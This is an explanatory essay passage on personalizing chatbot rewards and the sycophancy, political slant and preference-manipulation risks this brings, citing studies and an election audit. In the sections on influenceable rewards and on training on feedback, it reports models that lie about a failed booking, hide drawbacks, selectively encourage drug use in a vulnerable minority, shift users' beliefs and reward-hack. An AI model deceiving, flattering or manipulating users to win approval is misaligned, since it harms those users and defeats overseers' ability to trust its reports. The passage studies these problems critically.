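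An average can also hide a few people who strongly prefer agreement, and a per-user reward would favor agreement for them. Suppose a student, Mia, asks whether her application essay is ready to send, and it isn't. Honest criticism scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for agreement, while praise scores 0 for accuracy and 1 for agreement. Most students give accuracy a weight of 2 and agreement a weight of 1, but Mia gives accuracy a weight of 1 and agreement a weight of 2.

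A reward based on most students' weights favours criticism over praise by 2 to 1, and Mia's own reward reverses that ratio. With a weak KL penalty, the optimal policy under Mia's reward would almost always praise the essay. The pooled reward would have protected her from this because the other students prefer accuracy.

### Agreement with a known user

A chatbot can become more sycophantic when it has more information about a user, even without a reward fitted to that user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, with and without this context, and measured how often the models sided with the person asking. Adding a memory profile, a summary of what a model had learned about the user, increased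 agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. The profile had no significant effect on Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1, although Llama agreed more often when given the conversations themselves.

In a larger test, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each tailored to a particular made-up user and designed to draw unwarranted agreement. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. A different user's profile made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the message.

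Every model's rate rose, but by only 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus, compared with 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Together with the result for GPT 5.1, this suggests that a model can have personal information about a user without becoming much more sycophantic. The messages were meant to be difficult, so the rates don't measure how often models are sycophantic in ordinary use. Both studies also supplied the personal information as text, but training a model on each user's approval could have a larger or smaller effect.

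### Preferences, values and paternalism

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant, so measuring approval better would not solve the problem. They treat preferences as evidence of what matters to someone, because people construct preferences from values and reasons, often in response to a particular situation. A preference may therefore not carry over to another situation, and it may change as the person learns, reflects or adapts to bad circumstances.

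One response is to aim at informed preferences, meaning what a person would want if they knew more. This works for a low-income student who has never heard of the Pell Grant. But it doesn't settle which preferences to aim at when a person's values themselves change, because the later preferences may be no better informed than the earlier ones.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an assistant with the standards of a good assistant instead. A good assistant admits that it may not know what the person values and doesn't pretend to know the best option when a choice is hard. It also recognizes that a person's values can matter more than their immediate request, and respects other people's interests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say RLHF already works somewhat like this, because annotators usually judge whether a response is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally want it.

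An obvious objection is that overriding people's preferences for their own good is paternalistic. Sharma and colleagues share this worry, even though they document harm that users' approval can hide. They hold that people must discover their values for themselves, and that an AI that substitutes its own value judgements risks disempowering them, even with good intentions.

This reply is strong when an assistant takes over a decision. If a student knows the costs and still prefers an expensive college near home, a chatbot wrongs the student by hiding the application deadline. The reply is much weaker as a defence of flattery. Mia can still decide what to do about her essay after the chatbot tells her what is wrong with it, but false praise deprives her of information she needs to decide. If she says she knows about the problems and only wants encouragement tonight, the chatbot can encourage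 her without misleading her.

Respect for autonomy supports following a user's informed decisions, but not maximizing the user's approval. Harder cases remain, such as a person whose stated values come from an oppressive environment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim to settle what a good assistant should do in every case, and think society will have to decide that collectively.

### The interests of other people

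In the conflicts that Cheng and colleagues studied, the person who might be owed an apology never rates the chatbot's advice. A per-user reward gives weight to that person's interests only if the user cares about them.

Political information affects even more people, since everyone lives with the result of an election. CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, audited ChatGPT in the last days before the November 2026 US midterms. It recruited 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent questions about candidates, the administration, local election news and how to vote through each participant's own account. It sent each question twice with memory on and twice with it off.

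Two AI judges then rated the slant of each answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side), without knowing which answers had used memory. ChatGPT's answers vary even under the same memory setting, so the difference between two such answers served as the baseline. An answer with memory and one without it differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than this baseline, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale.

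With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party on average. They were at least a point closer to the participant's side in 19% of comparisons and at least a point further away in 14%. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The change in slant seemed to come from emphasis, since the sources ChatGPT cited leaned no further either way and its tone towards the candidates stayed the same.

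These results are preliminary, and Princeton CITP warns that the numbers may change. The effect is small, the shift for Republicans was not statistically clear on its own, and the ratings depend on AI judges. One measure that needs no judge partly supported the results. With memory on, 48% of answers to Democrats named the Republican candidate first, down from 56% with memory off, but the change for Republicans was small and could have been chance.

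The audit shows that answers to the same political question can depend on who asks, and that a user who sees only their own answer can't detect this. It doesn't show that training on approval caused the slant, because memory can also change an answer by adding information to the prompt. Nor did it test whether participants preferred the slanted answers or voted differently because of them. If users do approve of such answers, a per-user reward would give a developer no reason to correct the slant.

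### When a system changes what a user approves of

A reward fitted to Mia's choices treats her preferences as fixed, but months of praise might teach her to expect praise. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, represent this possibility by adding the user's condition, θ, to the usual framework of states and actions. Here θ includes the user's preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward for moving from state s to state s′ through action a is R_θ(s, a, s′), so it depends on the user's condition. The action can also change that condition, with probabilities

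T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

In the main example, Bob doesn't currently believe in conspiracy theories. A recommender system can either do nothing or show him conspiracy content, which would turn him into a believer. Bob now values each showing at −100, but as a believer he would value it at +100. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 to him whether or not he is a believer, and the system makes three choices.

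| Whose evaluation counts | Show the content three times | Never show it |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |
| Bob's at the start | −300 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | 300 | 0 |

A system that maximizes Bob's total approval over time will turn him into a believer, because two later gains outweigh one early loss. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time have roughly this objective. They liken standard RLHF to relying on Bob's evaluation at the end, since annotators judge a response after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

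Relying on Bob's original preferences seems safer here, but it can preserve a mistake. If Bob had already been a believer at the start, the system would keep showing him the content and would pull him back whenever he began to doubt it. Including Bob's condition in the state, which worked for the robot in the two corridors, doesn't help either. The system would know Bob's current condition but still not know whether to use his evaluation from before or after the change.

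We can't tell from the rewards alone whether the system's influence on a user is acceptable. Suppose the system offers mathematics lessons to a pupil who dislikes them at first and later loves them. The rewards could be exactly the same as Bob's, yet many people would approve of the influence.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. One cautious objective accepts a policy only if the user, in every condition they could reach, would consider it at least as good as doing nothing. This protects Bob, but it would also rule out the mathematics lessons. Making a system consider only the immediate reward isn't a reliable solution, because some influence earns reward immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets an immediate click even though it later loses the user's trust.

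### Training on feedback that can be gamed

These examples show that a system can have an incentive to influence people, but not that training would lead it to do so. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this by repeatedly training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024).

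The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the model told users the booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error and rated it better when it did. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more of them went ahead. This case is the closest to Bob's, since the simulated users enjoyed the experience and then rated the chatbot more highly. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this case was unrealistic.

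In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use. Only 2% of them would reward the chatbot for encouraging it. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and to give everyone else appropriate advice.

Suppose 2% of users approve only of encouragement and 98% approve only of sound advice. A model that gives everyone sound advice gets approval 98% of the time, but one that gives each group what it approves of gets it 100% of the time. The same mechanism raised the average utility in the college-aid example from 2.0 to 2.8, except that here the minority's approval is a bad guide to its interests. Because the model behaves well with 98% of users, an average over all users would hardly reveal the harm.

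The researchers' remedies worked only partly. Adding safety data did little in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the problem. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning, it usually justified its harmful advice as good for the user, so appealing to the user's welfare isn't enough by itself to prevent harm.

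The same pattern appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but all the users were simulated. Later evidence from real users shows milder problems. Han and colleagues trained a model partly on the "love" reactions that people leave on about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot. They combined a reward that predicted these reactions with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested two versions on live users. The version that gave "love" more weight received 28% more "love" reactions than the baseline, and the other received 9.7% more.

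Scores for helpfulness and safety fell somewhat in both versions. With too much weight on "love", the model began adding closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", a mild case of reward hacking. The reward model also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, since users rarely respond to a refusal with "love". Han and colleagues did not report manipulation of vulnerable users, and they used a single reward model for everyone. The trial therefore confirms that training on approval can distort a chatbot's behaviour, but it leaves open whether the targeting that Williams and colleagues found would occur with real people.

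### Personalization within limits

A common answer to these problems is to let a user's reward choose only among responses that meet limits shared by everyone:

maximize E[r_u(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref), using only responses y that the limits allow

If a limit rules out false praise, the system can still criticize Mia's essay bluntly or gently, and it can use her reward function to choose the gentle version. She gets the tone she likes and still learns that the essay isn't ready.

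Hannah Rose Kirk and others proposed a framework of this kind in 2023. Governments would set the outer bounds, organizations could add narrower ones, and users would personalize the system within both. OpenAI's Model Spec (its published rules for model behaviour) and the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 have a similar structure. Both let businesses that build on the models adjust default behaviour within the developer's limits, and let users adjust it further. ChatGPT users can write their own instructions, and after the GPT-4o update OpenAI promised a choice of several default personalities.

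Settings have an advantage over approval because people can choose them in advance instead of reacting to whatever pleases them at the moment. But a setting can conflict with what the user later wants. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant always followed her first request, she could never change her mind, but the request would be pointless if her latest one always overrode it. A waiting period before such a setting changes might respect both requests, although someone would have to decide how long it should be.

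A written limit also has to affect what training rewards. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update. Even a well-meant grading criterion can undermine such a limit. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI model write grading rules for several values, and its rules for supportiveness rewarded responses that validate the user's views. A small model trained on those rules agreed inappropriately 6.0 percentage points more often than one trained to do the opposite. The researchers chose the values because they were likely to cause this problem, but a "supportive" personality setting could cause it too if nobody distinguishes a kind tone from agreement.

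Some harms appear only across many responses. An answer about a Senate race can be accurate and polite and still be part of a pattern of favouring each user's party. A long series of conspiracy videos changes Bob, even though any one of them may be harmless. Limits would have to cover these patterns too, and checking for them means comparing answers across users or following the same user over time.

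### Who sets the limits

For now, developers set most of these limits, and their incentives don't always match their users' interests. Cheng and colleagues point out that sycophancy increases engagement, which gives developers little reason to reduce it. Han and colleagues chose "love" reactions partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. Continued use benefits the company, but people can keep using a chatbot that does them no good.

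After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it was exploring ways to bring broader, democratic feedback into ChatGPT's default behaviour. In August 2025 it reported the results of a survey of about 1,000 people on how its models should behave, and changed parts of the Model Spec in response. This gave the public some influence, but OpenAI wrote the questions and decided which suggestions to adopt.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected by an AI system to help agree on its standards. They suggest that, on questions of harm, the views of the people most exposed to it might count for more. Setting a shared limit still means combining conflicting views, so it again requires choosing an aggregation rule. That choice may be easier for limits than for whole answers, because people who want different answers about potassium can still agree that neither should be false. Agreement will be harder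 on political slant, or on when a chatbot should refuse a request.

### What a user profile reveals

Any method that adapts to individuals has to learn something about them, and they may not realize how much. In the study by Jain and colleagues, participants judged how well two models had inferred their political views from two weeks of ordinary conversations. The inferences were at least somewhat accurate for 71% of participants with GPT 4.1 Mini and 45% with Claude Sonnet 4.

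A list of user weights can reveal just as much. In the college-aid example, each time a student chose the fee-waiver answer, the odds that they had a low income tripled. Three such choices would raise the probability from 20% to 87%, even though the student never mentioned money. Replacing the student's name with an anonymous code wouldn't prevent this inference, and a student who looked at the 32 unlabelled weights would have no way to notice or correct it.

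Turning memory off only partly protects users' privacy. Princeton CITP notes that a chatbot often still has access to a user's full name, approximate location and information about how they use the service. Independent audits of personalized answers also reduce privacy, because auditors need access to those answers. In the election audit, participants could read every answer and hide personal details before sharing anything with the researchers.

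To take extra care with people who are easily led, a chatbot must first identify them, which may require the most sensitive information about users. The manipulative model in Williams and colleagues' experiment also learned to identify such people. A company can reduce this risk by applying the same protections to everyone where possible and asking for personal facts only when an answer depends on them. For example, the college chatbot could explain the Pell Grant's income limits to every student and let students work out whether they qualify.
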